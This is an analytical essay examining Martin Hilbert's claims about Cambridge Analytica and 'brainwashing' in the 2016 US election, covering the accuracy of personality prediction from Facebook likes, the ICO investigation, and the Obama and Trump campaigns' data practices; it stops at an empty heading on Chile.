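# Martin Hilbert on Cambridge Analytica, Trump and data-driven campaigns

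## What Hilbert said in 2017 and who repeated it

Martin Hilbert is a German social scientist at the University of California, Davis, who studies how societies store, exchange and process information. On 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump took office as US president, the Chilean weekly The Clinic published a long interview with him by the journalist Daniel Hopenhayn. Its headline quoted Hilbert: "Obama and Trump used Big Data to wash brains." Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm and offshoot of the British SCL Group, came to represent this practice. In the 2016 campaign it worked first for Senator Ted Cruz and then for Trump.

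On 17 March 2018, the Observer and The New York Times published the revelations that turned Cambridge Analytica into an international scandal (Suárez-Gonzalo, 2018, *Tus likes ¿tu voto?*). The academic Aleksandr Kogan had used a personality quiz to gather Facebook data on participants and their friends, and Facebook maintained that sharing the data with Cambridge Analytica broke its terms. The Argentine newspaper La Nación put the number of users affected at about 87 million in *La confianza, según Facebook*.

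Big data means very large sets of digital records and the methods for finding patterns in them. Campaigns use it for microtargeting, which means sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on what the campaign knows about them. The older method, demographic profiling, sorts people by age, sex or place, while psychographic profiling sorts them by estimated personality, values or fears. Psychographic profiling often uses the five-factor model (OCEAN), which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry). Alexander Nix, then Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, illustrated the psychographic approach in 2016 with two advertisements for gun rights. In *Poder y subjetividad en la era del Big Data*, an undergraduate thesis on data and elections, Mercadé de Luna (2017) describes one for voters high in neuroticism,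 which showed burglars breaking into a house, and one for introverted, agreeable voters, which presented gun ownership as a value passed from one generation to the next.

### Hilbert's career

Hilbert came to this subject through measuring information. In 2011 he and Priscila López published an estimate in *Science* of how much information the world's technology could store, communicate and compute. By early 2017 he was giving the total as more than five zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), doubling every two years. Santillán Vásquez (2018) quoted this figure back to him in an interview in *La etapa de evolución social en la que nos encontramos ya está*.

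Hilbert's *Curriculum Vitae* (2019) lists an exchange year at the University of Chile in 2000–2001, then posts from 2001 to 2014 at the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) in Santiago, where he coordinated the Information Society Programme. He was on academic leave from August 2008 to December 2012 and took a second doctorate at the University of Southern California under the sociologist Manuel Castells. Biographies of him usually mention "15 years" at the United Nations, but he held posts there for about thirteen years and worked for about nine of them. He joined Davis in 2014, became a full professor in 2019 and chairs the university's emphasis in computational social science, the study of society through digital records and computer models.

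Hilbert had been interested in democracy for at least a decade before the interview. He published a book on digital processes and democratic theory in 2007 and an article on electronic democracy in 2009. In 2018 he co-wrote a three-country comparison of methods for predicting elections from social media. Judging by their titles, none of the journal articles he lists up to July 2019 is about whether campaign messages change votes.

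### The argument behind the headline

Hilbert explained steps that lead to the headline's conclusion in a conversation with Santillán Vásquez, published in the January–June 2018 issue of Contratexto, a University of Lima journal.

Hilbert began with how much digital traces reveal. He told Santillán Vásquez that social scientists used to explain about 20 per cent of the variance in whatever they studied, and that big data now lets them make predictions of 80 or 90 per cent. He said he could use the location record of someone's phone to predict, with 90 per cent probability, where that person would be in two years. The comparison is loose because explained variance and predictive accuracy are different measures. If nine people in ten share a trait, a guesser who always answers "yes" is right 90 per cent of the time but has explained none of the variation between people. Predicting where someone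 will be also doesn't show what would change that person's mind. The interviewer brought up the prediction of personality from Facebook likes. Hilbert did not dispute it and went on to politics, though he has often given figures for such predictions elsewhere.

Hilbert then turned to the message. He said a politician today watches the reactions on Twitter while still speaking, adjusts the speech and tells different people different things. He granted that this is not new, but said the digital age adds scale. A campaign, he said, sends the same sentence in 200,000 versions, tailored to psychological profiles of people's fears.

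Hilbert then said that people hear what they want to hear, which he called populism, not democracy, and that this is why many populists reach power, for example in the United States. He gave no estimate of how many votes the messages had moved, and treated the election result as evidence of their effect. He also mixed two claims. A candidate who tells frightened voters what they already want to hear may win their support without changing any opinions, whereas "washing brains" implies that opinions change. The first claim could well be true even if the second is false.

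Finally, Hilbert argued that digital technology has undermined representative democracy. Representatives, in his view, hold a free mandate. Voters pick someone they trust to reach the conclusion they would reach themselves if they had time to think a matter through, and a parliament of such people filters public opinion. He argued that this filter has broken because citizens now demand that politicians do exactly what they tell them, and politicians in turn try to control and brainwash citizens. He did not think direct democracy would do any better, and he said he did not know how to reinvent democracy.

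Hilbert thinks representation requires independent judgement, and politicians who follow Twitter by the hour would have given that up even if targeted advertisements never changed a vote. This half of the argument has nothing to do with Cambridge Analytica. The other half, about controlling voters, depends on the messages working.

### From one interview to a reputation

Other outlets soon took up the theme. In March 2017, La Capital, of Mar del Plata in Argentina, printed an interview with a milder headline, in which Hilbert said that technology is not deterministic and that society has to build it. In April, BBC Mundo, the BBC's Spanish-language service, published an interview by Gerardo Lissardy, which also appeared in Portuguese. Its title called Hilbert a big data guru and quoted him as saying, "Democracy is not prepared for the digital age and is being destroyed." Infobae in Argentina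 and La Segunda in Chile followed in October, and El Mundo in Spain followed in November, also using "guru" in its headline.

Official bodies also invited Hilbert. He notes that he gave a keynote that October for the tenth anniversary of Uruguay's digital agenda, and in November he had an engagement with Chile's Contraloría General, the state audit office. In 2018 he organised an event on big data and democracy at the Library of Congress in Washington, where he was a visiting scholar. These invitations are weak evidence of how much the interview helped him, since he had been addressing ministers and regulators in the region since his years at ECLAC. The press interviews he selects for his CV are stronger evidence. Before 2017 they are mostly about quantities of information, broadband and the digital divide, and from January 2017 onwards nearly all of them are about technology's hold over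 people and politics.

In May 2018 Chile's Universidad Alberto Hurtado gave Hopenhayn its Premio Periodismo de Excelencia for the best written interview, as The Clinic reported. Hilbert lists the prize among his own awards. It recognised the journalism and is not evidence that people were in fact susceptible to brainwashing. The ceremony took place two months after the scandal had made the interview's subject famous.

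### Who warned first

By 2021 the interview was being used as a credential for Hilbert. La Nación, in *Martin Hilbert* (2021), introduced him as the man who had raised the alarm about Cambridge Analytica's role in Trump's victory a year before the scandal broke. HiCue Speakers, a commercial agency that offers him for talks, says nearly the same in its profile, *Martin Hilbert*. Both are right about the timing, since The Clinic's interview came fourteen months before the revelations of March 2018. But this is a modest distinction, because many others were ahead of the scandal too.

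Cambridge Analytica was already publicly known by January 2017. Mercadé de Luna dates its emergence from obscurity to 20 November 2015, when Leave.EU, one of the campaigns for Britain to leave the European Union, announced that it had hired the firm. The firm's work for Cruz also drew press coverage in that period, including a Guardian report in December 2015. In September 2016 Nix explained his methods at the Concordia Summit, a conference for business and government. He said that an owner who wants to keep strangers off a private beach could put up a sign saying it is private property, but that a sign warning of sharks would work much better, whether or not there were any. On 9 November, the day after the election, the company claimed in a statement that it had played an "integral part" in Trump's win.

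In December 2016 the Swiss magazine Das Magazin published an article by Hannes Grassegger and Mikael Krogerus that connected these pieces. It already contained most of what people remember from Hilbert, and Mercadé de Luna relies on its English version and summarises it at length. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had found that Facebook likes reveal personal traits. He then realised that the method also worked in reverse, so someone with the data could search for all the anxious fathers or all the angry introverts. Kogan had approached Kosinski in early 2014 about access to his data for SCL, the parent company. Nix boasted of having profiled the personality of every adult in the United States.

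In Hilbert's account, as in Das Magazin's, a campaign uses a person's digital trace to build a psychological profile, then uses the profile to aim a message at a fear. He seems to have added the comparison with Obama and the theory of democracy. The overlap does not show that he took the story from Das Magazin, because Kosinski's findings and the company's advertising were public, and Hilbert knew the field well enough to connect them himself. But the two accounts cannot independently confirm each other, because much of what they share comes from the same few studies and the same sales talk.

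Hilbert has a better claim to having brought the story to a large Spanish-speaking public early. Magnani, an Argentine science journalist, wrote about algorithms, big data and politics in the May–June 2017 issue of the magazine Nueva Sociedad, about four months after The Clinic's interview. Mercadé de Luna's thesis, which also compares Obama's 2012 campaign with Trump's, is from the same year.

### After the scandal

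When the scandal broke, Hilbert thought the uproar ignored the underlying problem. Hopenhayn interviewed him a second time for The Clinic in April 2018, and the headline of *Martin Hilbert y el escándalo de Facebook* quoted him as saying, "We are attacking the symptoms, but not the disease."

In *La democracia en la encrucijada digital*, an article from 2018 or soon after for the magazine of the University of Chile's computer science department, Hilbert argued that democracy is in essence a problem of information processing and that its institutions date from a time when information moved at the speed of a horse. After Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860, Californians waited five days to learn who had won. Hilbert argued that the mismatch between such institutions and present technology lets some groups pursue an anti-democratic agenda. He also stated as fact that surveillance, manipulation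 and armies of bots have repeatedly influenced elections. The works he cited for this include a study of bots in the 2016 campaign and his own research on echo chambers, neither of which is about microtargeted advertising.

The article centers on a trade-off between how many people take part in a decision and how fully each can express a view. Direct democracy includes everyone but limits each citizen to a yes or no, which is one bit of information. Representative democracy allows long and subtle argument, but only among a few people. Hilbert proposed that machine learning could ease the trade-off by condensing detailed opinions from everyone.

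He tried a small version of this with 126 students, who answered questions on eight health policy issues that divided "Obamacare" from the Republican counter-proposal. His team applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the few combinations of answers along which people differ most. Four combinations accounted for 63 per cent of the variance, and all of them cut across party lines. In each, stronger support for the Obamacare option on one issue went with relatively more support for the Republican option on another. The team turned the four patterns into imaginary representatives, and two weeks later 89 per cent of the students came back to rank them. The winner favoured Obamacare on women's health and the Republican plan on Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. Hilbert saw this as a bargain that neither party offered. The group was small, and he cautioned that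 the results were averages and that no method can always satisfy everyone.

In what Hilbert called an extreme version of the proposal, a deep neural network would replace much of what Congress does. He warned against picturing a magic machine that turns the will of the people into sound laws, and he thought countries would have to rewrite their constitutions first. The same methods could serve a campaign, and Hilbert mentioned drafting political messages as one use. He attributed the harm done so far to funding, because investors and governments had paid for machine learning that improves marketing and national security, while hardly anyone had paid for technology that improves democracy.

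Hilbert's later warnings reach well beyond elections. In a piece for the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio, Hilbert (2019) wrote that humanity needs to evolve quickly to guide machines that think better than the human brain in many areas. Two years later he told La Nación that the risk of humanity ceasing to exist was as grave as global warming or the pandemic, though he did not expect a war with Terminators. He said people had worried about machines overtaking the best human abilities, when a machine need only master human weaknesses such as lust, envy and anger. His main example was now YouTube's recommendation system, and he connected conspiracy theories with the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He pointed out that the law forbids doctors, lawyers and priests to exploit what they know of a person's weaknesses, while Facebook and Google make their sales that way. He suggested regulation,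 restraint by the companies, and meditation as remedies.

Hilbert still sometimes discusses elections in his talks. In early 2024 he warned that artificial intelligence could be used as a weapon to undermine democracy. In November 2025 he spoke instead about what social media algorithms can learn about children and about teenagers at risk.

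## Predicting personality from Facebook likes

Hilbert starts from the idea that a computer can infer people's personalities from their digital traces. The figures he and others give for this come mostly from two studies of Facebook likes. Michal Kosinski, the psychologist in Das Magazin's article, co-wrote both.

### How the model works

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) drew on 58,466 volunteers in the United States who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality. About 54,000 of them had answered a 20-item questionnaire that scored them on the five traits. The researchers also had the volunteers' likes, an average of 170 per person.

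They arranged the likes in a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 things people had liked, such as bands, brands, films and slogans. Each cell contained 1 if the volunteer had liked the thing and 0 if not. Only about ten million of the more than three billion cells contained a 1. The table also had nearly as many columns as rows, and a regression on a table of that shape can fit its data almost perfectly just by picking up coincidences.

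The researchers therefore compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, a method that finds sets of pages that the same people tend to like. They kept the 100 strongest patterns, so that 100 numbers described each volunteer instead of 55,814. A linear regression then predicted each trait from those numbers:

score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here the Cs are one person's 100 numbers, and the regression sets α and the βs so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the questionnaire scores. With these weights, anyone who has a person's likes can calculate that person's score, even if they never took the test. This makes the method attractive to a campaign, which could never get millions of voters to fill in a questionnaire.

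To check the model, the researchers split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine and predicted the scores of the tenth, and repeated this for each group. The accuracies they reported are therefore for people whose data they had not used to fit the weights. But those people came from the same pool of app users, whose average age was about 26, so an electorate could well be harder to predict.

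The links between pages and traits often have no obvious explanation. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, and people who liked Hello Kitty tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness. Fewer than 5 per cent of volunteers labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model had to combine many weak hints from popular pages such as Britney Spears.

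### How accurate it is

Kosinski and colleagues measured the accuracy of their personality predictions by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and at most 0.30 for the other three traits, including neuroticism, the trait that matters most for a message built on fear.

Later research has found much the same. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues of predictions from many kinds of social media data. The correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, with neuroticism at 0.33. Adding demographic information, such as age and sex, to the digital traces improved the predictions for agreeableness and neuroticism.

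Part of the error comes from the questionnaire. When people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50. The model's predictions correlated with openness scores at 0.43, which is nearly as high. For the other traits, the model's correlations were about half as high as those between repeated tests.

The second study, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), compared a model's predictions with the judgements of people who knew the volunteers. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a longer questionnaire of 100 items, and could invite friends and relatives to judge them on a 10-item version. The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, while the friends' judgements correlated with them at 0.49. The model probably did better than in 2013 partly because the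 longer questionnaire gives a more reliable score to predict.

According to *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge press release on the study, the model needed 10 likes to judge personality better than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. The human judges were at a disadvantage because ten questions capture less than a hundred, but the researchers found that their accuracy was typical of decades of earlier studies. A bigger limitation is that many people don't have enough likes. The median volunteer in the 2013 study had 68, just short of the number the model needed to beat a friend or roommate.

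### What the correlations mean for one person

*Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that a prediction with a correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16 per cent of the variance in the trait. With a correlation of 0.56, it accounts for 31 per cent. Both figures are much nearer the 20 per cent Hilbert gave for the old social science than the 80 or 90 per cent he claimed for big data.

A campaign might want to know only whether a voter is more or less anxious than average. A coin toss would be wrong for half of voters. If actual and predicted scores together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and have correlation r, the model is wrong for a fraction arccos(r)/π of voters.

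| Prediction | Correlation | People placed on the wrong side of average, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 50 |
| Neuroticism from likes, at the 2013 study's upper figure | 0.30 | 40 |
| Extraversion from likes, 2013 study | 0.40 | 37 |
| A friend's judgement, 2015 study | 0.49 | 34 |
| The model's judgement, 2015 study | 0.56 | 31 |

The computer's advantage over friends in the study thus amounts to about three fewer mistakes per hundred people. Friends are not very good at predicting personality either, at least when judged against the volunteer's own answers.

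A campaign can still gain from a weak prediction, because it doesn't have to be right about any particular voter. Suppose it sends an advertisement to the fifth of voters with the highest predicted neuroticism. At a correlation of 0.30, and with the same bell curve, about 33 in 100 of them would actually belong to the most neurotic fifth, compared with 20 in 100 if the campaign had picked voters at random. A business sending millions of advertisements might pay for that improvement, even though about two thirds of the audience would get a message designed for somebody else.

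Likes predicted politics much better than personality. Kosinski and colleagues' model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent of cases, gay from straight men in 88 per cent, and gay from straight women in 75 per cent. These percentages are for comparisons between two people, so given one gay man and one straight man, the model picks out the gay man 88 times in 100. Finding the gay men in a whole population is much harder because they are only a small share of it, 4.3 per cent of the men in the sample. A model this accurate can label about 80 per cent of each group correctly. Among 1,000 men, it would correctly flag 34 of the 43 gay men and wrongly flag about 190 straight men.

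People can disagree about how to use even a correct personality score. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that an insurance advertisement might emphasise security for neurotic users and threats for emotionally stable ones. In his gun rights example, Nix did the opposite and aimed the threat of burglars at neurotic voters.

### Hilbert's figures

In 2021 Hilbert told La Nación that with 10 likes artificial intelligence knows you better than your colleagues do, with 100 better than your family, with 150 better than your partner and your mother, and with 200 better than you know yourself. His figure for colleagues matches the study's. The study's threshold for family members, including mothers, was 150 likes, which matches his figure for mothers but not his figure of 100 for family. Its threshold for a spouse was 300, twice Hilbert's number.

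The study gave no number of likes at which a computer knows you better than you know yourself, and its main comparison could not have produced one. It treated people's own questionnaire answers as correct and measured how closely the computer's and friends' answers matched them, so nobody could be more accurate than the person who filled in the questionnaire. The number cited for this claim has also varied, and El Mundo's headline in November 2017 put it at 250 likes.

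One finding comes close to what Hilbert said. Youyou and colleagues also tested how well personality scores predicted other things about people, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's scores predicted some of these better than the scores from people's own questionnaires did. One possible reason is that a score calculated from likes retains some information about a person's habits and politics that five trait scores from a questionnaire would lose. The result falls far short of showing that a machine knows people better than they know themselves.

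Hilbert also told La Nación that Facebook can predict sexual orientation with more than 90 per cent precision, and that the way people open and close windows on their phones predicts personality at more than 80 per cent. If he meant the 2013 study, the first figure is a little high for men and far too high for women. *Toward Psychoinformatics* mentions correlations between personality and phone-calling behaviour that are about as strong as those for likes. With a correlation of 0.40, predictions place 63 people in 100 on the correct side of average. Where Hilbert's figures differ from the published ones, they all overstate how accurate the predictions were.

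### What Cambridge Analytica held

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the firm for three years and reviewed 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Its final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), describes how Kogan's app, thisisyourdigitallife, worked. Kogan modelled how users' quiz answers related to their likes, much as Kosinski had done. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about a user's friends unless the friends had blocked this in their privacy settings. Only about 300,000 people worldwide used the app, so nearly all of the 87 million people in Facebook's upper estimate were friends who had never taken the quiz. Any personality scores for these friends were predictions.

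Facebook began to restrict this kind of access in April 2014, and the changes took full effect a year later. In May 2014, Kogan applied to keep his access for research after that date. Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms, but it left the app running through the grace period. In June, Kogan's company, Global Science Research, signed a contract to sell the data, or scores modelled from it, to SCL.

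Cambridge Analytica eventually received data on about 30 million US voters, far fewer than 87 million. The first four batches, in autumn 2014, covered 2.1 million. Because these were American voters, the ICO concluded that the firm could not have used Kogan's data in the Brexit referendum. The firm appears to have done only limited work for Leave.EU, on membership data from the UK Independence Party.

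The firm matched Kogan's records to its own by name, date of birth and location. A voter's entry could then combine an address and commercial data with scores for partisanship, voting frequency and personality. By September 2015 the firm held about 570 data points on likes and ten on psychology for each of the 30 million. Its voter files and consumer data covered as many as 160 million people.

Cambridge Analytica's marketing claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. Nix's claim to have profiled every American adult's personality looks even weaker, since Kogan's data covered only about an eighth as many people. The firm did use the Facebook group to model partisanship and other characteristics, and then scored everyone in its database. For people whose likes it didn't have, it must have based the scores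 on other information, such as voting records and shopping.

Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty to the ICO in 2019. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* adds that the US Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine on the company that July. Both penalties were for how Facebook had treated its users' data and are not evidence that the profiles worked.

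The ICO found that SCL built the profiles mainly with free, widely used software libraries, testing various standard models to see which predicted best. It saw no proprietary technology. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO judged that their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". This is a common problem, because a model can learn quirks of its training data that don't recur elsewhere. The ICO gave no accuracy figure. Even if the scores were as good as those in the 2013 study, they would have put about four voters in ten on the wrong side of average for neuroticism.

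Internal messages showed that some staff were sceptical too, and worried about the gap between what the company told the public and what it could do. Yet SCL sought as much detail as it could get on the 30 million voters, and in 2015 it was still discussing running its own version of Kogan's survey so that it could train the models itself. The firm evidently thought the profiles were worth having, but a company that sells predictions to campaigns can profit from them even if they are inaccurate.

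## What the Obama and Trump campaigns did with data

The headline of Hilbert's interview mentioned Obama and Trump in one sentence, as if they had used the same method. Both campaigns used data to choose which voters to contact, and both relied on Facebook, but each campaign's main tools did not require an estimate of anyone's personality.

### Obama's scores and Facebook app

An American campaign usually starts from the voter file, a record of registered voters that state officials keep. It shows who voted in past elections, but not whom they chose. Campaigns interview a sample of these people, look for what distinguishes supporters from opponents, and use the pattern to score everyone else. One score estimates how likely a person is to support the candidate, and another how likely they are to vote. Campaigns can then remind likely supporters who may not vote, such as someone with a 90 per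 cent chance of supporting Obama but only a 30 per cent chance of voting, and try to persuade people who always vote but could go either way.

Rayid Ghani, chief scientist of Obama's 2012 campaign, wrote in *Why what Cambridge Analytica did was Unacceptable* that the campaign built most of its models from the voter file. He published his account after the scandal broke, to answer people who said that Obama's team had done the same as Cambridge Analytica. He had a reputation to defend, but he was specific about what the team collected.

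The Obama campaign emailed people on its mailing list and asked them to authorise a Facebook app. Clicking opened a Facebook permission window that named Obama for America as the requester. Those who agreed let the campaign see their posts, likes, photos and demographic details, and similar information about their friends. About a million supporters agreed, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Trump campaign’s embrace of Facebook shows company’s growing reach in elections* (2017).

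The campaign then identified which of a supporter's friends it most wanted to register or bring to the polls, and estimated how likely each was to act if asked. It gave the supporter a list of names, and the supporter decided whether to get in touch. Ghani said the campaign did not get the friends' contact details from Facebook and could not approach them itself. According to the Benton Institute's *Obama Campaign’s “Targeted Share” App Also Used Facebook Data From Millions*, the app was especially useful for reaching people in their twenties who had only mobile phones.

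The supporters knew who was asking for their data and that the purpose was political, but their friends had no say. En Segundos, a Dominican news site, reported that nobody told the friends about the strategy and that the campaign used their data without permission. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) nevertheless treats the app as an ethical use of microtargeting, because the supporters had consented and the campaign had followed Facebook's terms. That is a weak defence of using the friends' data, and Ghani partly concedes this. He welcomed Facebook's decision to close this kind of access in 2015, because he thought people should not be able to give away a friend's data without the friend's permission.

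Kogan's app used the same opening in Facebook's system as the Obama campaign's, but he presented it as research. Obama's campaign asked for data in its own name and, by Ghani's account, gave it to nobody else. Ghani also said that his team built no psychographic models from Facebook data. A message from a friend may be more persuasive than an advertisement, but it is a poor example of brainwashing, since the recipient knows the sender and can argue back. Ghani thought the campaign's app had reached people it would otherwise have missed, but that Obama would probably have won without it.

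### Trump's operation in San Antonio

Trump's digital director, Brad Parscale, had made websites for Trump's companies since 2011 and had no political experience. According to *Trump 2016* (Rodríguez-Andrés, 2018), Parscale designed the campaign's first site in his living room in San Antonio and ended up with a team of more than a hundred people. Trump had said publicly that campaigns overrated data, so Parscale had to persuade him to pay for it.

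The operation began largely as a way to raise money. When Trump secured the nomination, he had almost no fundraising organisation, and his staff turned to Facebook to find donors quickly. The Republican National Committee sent Gary Coby to direct digital advertising and fundraising. Facebook sales employees worked beside the campaign's staff, a service the company regularly gives large advertisers. Clinton's team declined the same arrangement. The Anchorage Daily News reported that teams of staff and outside ad buyers in San Antonio competed to turn Facebook users into donors, and that the winners got more money to spend.

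Two Facebook tools connected the advertising to voter data. With Custom Audiences, a campaign uploads a list of people and Facebook finds their accounts. Privacy International's *Emerging analysis explains how Trump campaign used Facebook's tools to target users* reports that Lookalike Audiences finds other users who resemble the people on that list, perhaps because they like the same pages. Parscale's team had its own database, Project Alamo, with information on 14 million persuadable voters in the decisive states, and supplemented it with the Republican National Committee's database.

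Days after the election, a Facebook data scientist compared Trump's and Clinton's campaigns in an internal paper. Bloomberg obtained the paper, and its report appears in Free Malaysia Today as *Trump’s campaign says it was better at Facebook, and Facebook agrees* (2018). More than a quarter of Trump's Facebook spending drew on outside voter files and the lookalike tool, while Clinton spent only 4 per cent on that tool. Trump spent 84 per cent of his budget on advertisements that asked people to do something, such as donate, and Clinton spent 56 per cent of hers. According to the paper, Trump spent $44 million between June and November, and Clinton spent $28 million. People familiar with the spending had told Anchorage Daily News that Trump spent about $70 million, nearly all of it in the last four months, so the difference in dates cannot explain why this figure is higher than the paper's.

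### Did Trump's campaign use personality profiles?

Cambridge Analytica worked for Ted Cruz before it joined Trump's campaign in the summer of 2016. *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (Grassegger, 2016), the English version of the Das Magazin article, describes a screen that Nix said the firm had built for Cruz. Nix started with a map of Iowa covered in dots, removed everyone who was not a Republican, then everyone already convinced, and kept narrowing until he reached one named man, with his address, interests and personality. In December 2015 Cruz's team credited his rise partly to psychological uses of data. This is better evidence than a sales presentation because it came from the client. But another political client told Advertising Age that the firm's embedded staff were "like an extra wheel", but called its voter modelling excellent. Cruz paid the firm at least $5.8 million, won Iowa and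 left the race in May 2016.

The firm had about a dozen people in San Antonio working for the Trump campaign, which paid it $100,000 in July, $250,000 in August and $5 million in September. Nix told Grassegger that "pretty much every message" from Trump was data-driven, but this is a weaker claim than it sounds, since it is true of any advertisement that a campaign tests or targets with a voter list. Grassegger also reported two findings that don't require personality scores: the firm found that a preference for American-made cars was a good sign of a potential Trump voter, and data analysis led the campaign to concentrate on Michigan and Wisconsin in the final weeks.

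Hilbert wrote that from July 2016, Trump's canvassers had an app that showed the political views and personality types of the people in a house and suggested how to talk to each type. Cambridge Analytica had sorted Americans into 32 types. If this is right, canvassers did use psychographics on some voters, though in person at their doors.

After the German article appeared, a spokesperson for the firm said that "psychographics was hardly used at all" and that the company did not use data from Facebook. The Outline's *How hyper-targeted psychometric data may have helped Trump win* pointed out that the firm had previously contradicted the claim about Facebook. The firm had in fact received Kogan's data, so its statements are weak evidence either way. Still, psychographics was the product that set the firm apart, and it had a commercial reason not to admit that its most famous client had hardly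 used it. Parscale went further in October 2017, telling CBS's 60 Minutes that he had not used psychographics because he did not think it worked, though he also had a reason to keep the credit for his own team.

The two best-known whistleblowers cannot settle the matter. Christopher Wylie left SCL in the second half of 2014 and Brittany Kaiser in early 2018, according to Laterza's *Could Cambridge Analytica Have Delivered Donald Trump’s 2016 Presidential Victory?* (2021). Wylie therefore knows how the firm developed its methods but did not see what it did for Trump. Kaiser worked in business development, where she would have known the sales pitch better than the advertising. Laterza argues that sceptics look at psychographics in isolation and overlook the firm's other methods, including its in-depth qualitative research on voters. This is a good reason not to dismiss the whole firm, but it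 does not show that Trump's messages were tailored to voters' personalities. Laterza grants that there is no conclusive evidence, because researchers cannot examine the firm's models and data.

Some readers took the ICO's 2020 letter as an acquittal, as in the title of the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020). In Byline Times (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair objected that the letter addressed a narrow question. Neither the letter nor any other public record establishes which messages Trump's campaign sent to which voters.

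Cambridge Analytica most likely gave the Trump campaign ordinary voter modelling, perhaps with some use of personality types in canvassing. There is very little evidence that psychographic profiles shaped the campaign's Facebook advertising.

### Messages meant to keep people at home

There is stronger evidence that Trump's campaign tried to discourage some of Clinton's potential voters. Shortly before the election, a senior Trump official told Bloomberg reporters about efforts to "suppress" their vote. Rodríguez-Andrés lists the targets as idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans. One advertisement, animated in the style of South Park, used a 1996 speech in which Clinton called some young criminals "superpredators". Grassegger adds that the campaign gave residents of Miami's Little Haiti news about the Clinton Foundation's failures after the Haitian earthquake.

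The campaign could show such material as "dark posts", advertisements that appeared only in the feeds of chosen users, so reporters and opponents might never see them. Ghani found this troubling whoever did it. Cambridge Analytica denied taking part in efforts to discourage voting. But in September 2020, Channel 4 News in Britain reported a strategy to deter millions of Black Americans from voting, and said it had a Cambridge Analytica database covering almost 200 million people. Laterza found the evidence convincing and hoped the broadcaster would share the data with researchers.

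People on the winning side had reason to exaggerate the size of the effort. Rodríguez-Andrés cites a press claim that the campaign spent $150 million in its last weeks on Facebook and Instagram advertisements aimed at these groups. That is more than twice the highest estimate above for all its Facebook spending. The groups were also mostly demographic, and a campaign can show Black voters a video about "superpredators" without using personality tests.

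### Where the 175,000 versions come from

As evidence of tailored messages, Hilbert wrote in slides from 2018 that Trump's campaign ran 175,000 variations of his arguments around the third television debate, which differed in title, subtitle, colour, picture and video. In his conversation with Santillán Vásquez, the figure became 200,000 versions fitted to people's fears.

The number comes from a November 2016 report in Wired. Engadget's *Trump's Facebook focus helped him win the election* (2016) summarised it on 15 November, and Print & Promo quotes the passage. On a normal day the campaign ran 40,000 to 50,000 variants of its advertisements to see how they performed, for instance with or without subtitles, or as a still picture or a video. On the day of the third debate it ran 175,000. Wired also interviewed Coby, who may have supplied the figure. Anchorage Daily News later reported the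 same total for that day and said the advertisements brought in $9 million in donations.

Three weeks after Wired reported the number, Das Magazin repeated it with a new explanation. The article still described versions that differed in headings, colours, captions and the choice of photo or video, but it now said the purpose was to reach each recipient "in the optimal psychological way". Hilbert's slide follows this wording so closely that he probably took the number from the article or from someone who had. His later version kept the psychological explanation but no longer mentioned colours or captions.

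The University of Warwick's press release *Facebook political advertising boosted Trump turnout by up to ten per cent* (October 2018) wrongly gives 175,000 as the number of ad versions for the whole campaign, and the Spanish science news agency SINC repeated the error in *La publicidad segmentada en Facebook aumentó un 10% los votantes de Trump* (2018). Facebook's internal paper gives 5.9 million for Trump, about 34 times the Warwick figure, and 66,000 for Clinton. Trump's total averages about 37,000 a day from 1 June to the election, close to Wired's figure for a normal day.

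Nobody wrote 175,000 separate messages, because software can combine ten headlines, ten pictures, five captions and five colours into 2,500 advertisements, and showing each to 70 audiences makes 175,000. The numbers of parts and audiences in this example are invented, but the campaign did combine its messages with factors such as age, device and recent donations. Most of the versions would differ in ways unrelated to anyone's fears.

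In an ad variation test, or A/B test, a campaign shows versions of an ad to comparable groups, counts clicks or donations, and spends more on whichever does best. It does not need to know why a red button beats a blue one. Tailoring to personality instead starts with a theory about the voter. The campaign estimates that someone is anxious and shows that person a message written for anxious people. To find out whether the tailoring helps, it would also have to show the same message to calm people and compare the responses.

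The two methods can produce similar advertising. Gerrit Lansing, the Republican National Committee's former digital chief, explained that the campaign looked for something that worked fast, which Facebook would then show to more people. If anxious people click more often on a picture of a burglar, Facebook's system may learn to show it to people like them, even though nobody has measured their anxiety. So the advertising could still have played on fear without psychographic profiles. But Hilbert described 200,000 messages written for known fears, while the reports describe a very large search for whatever made people click and donate.

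### Piñera's campaign in Chile

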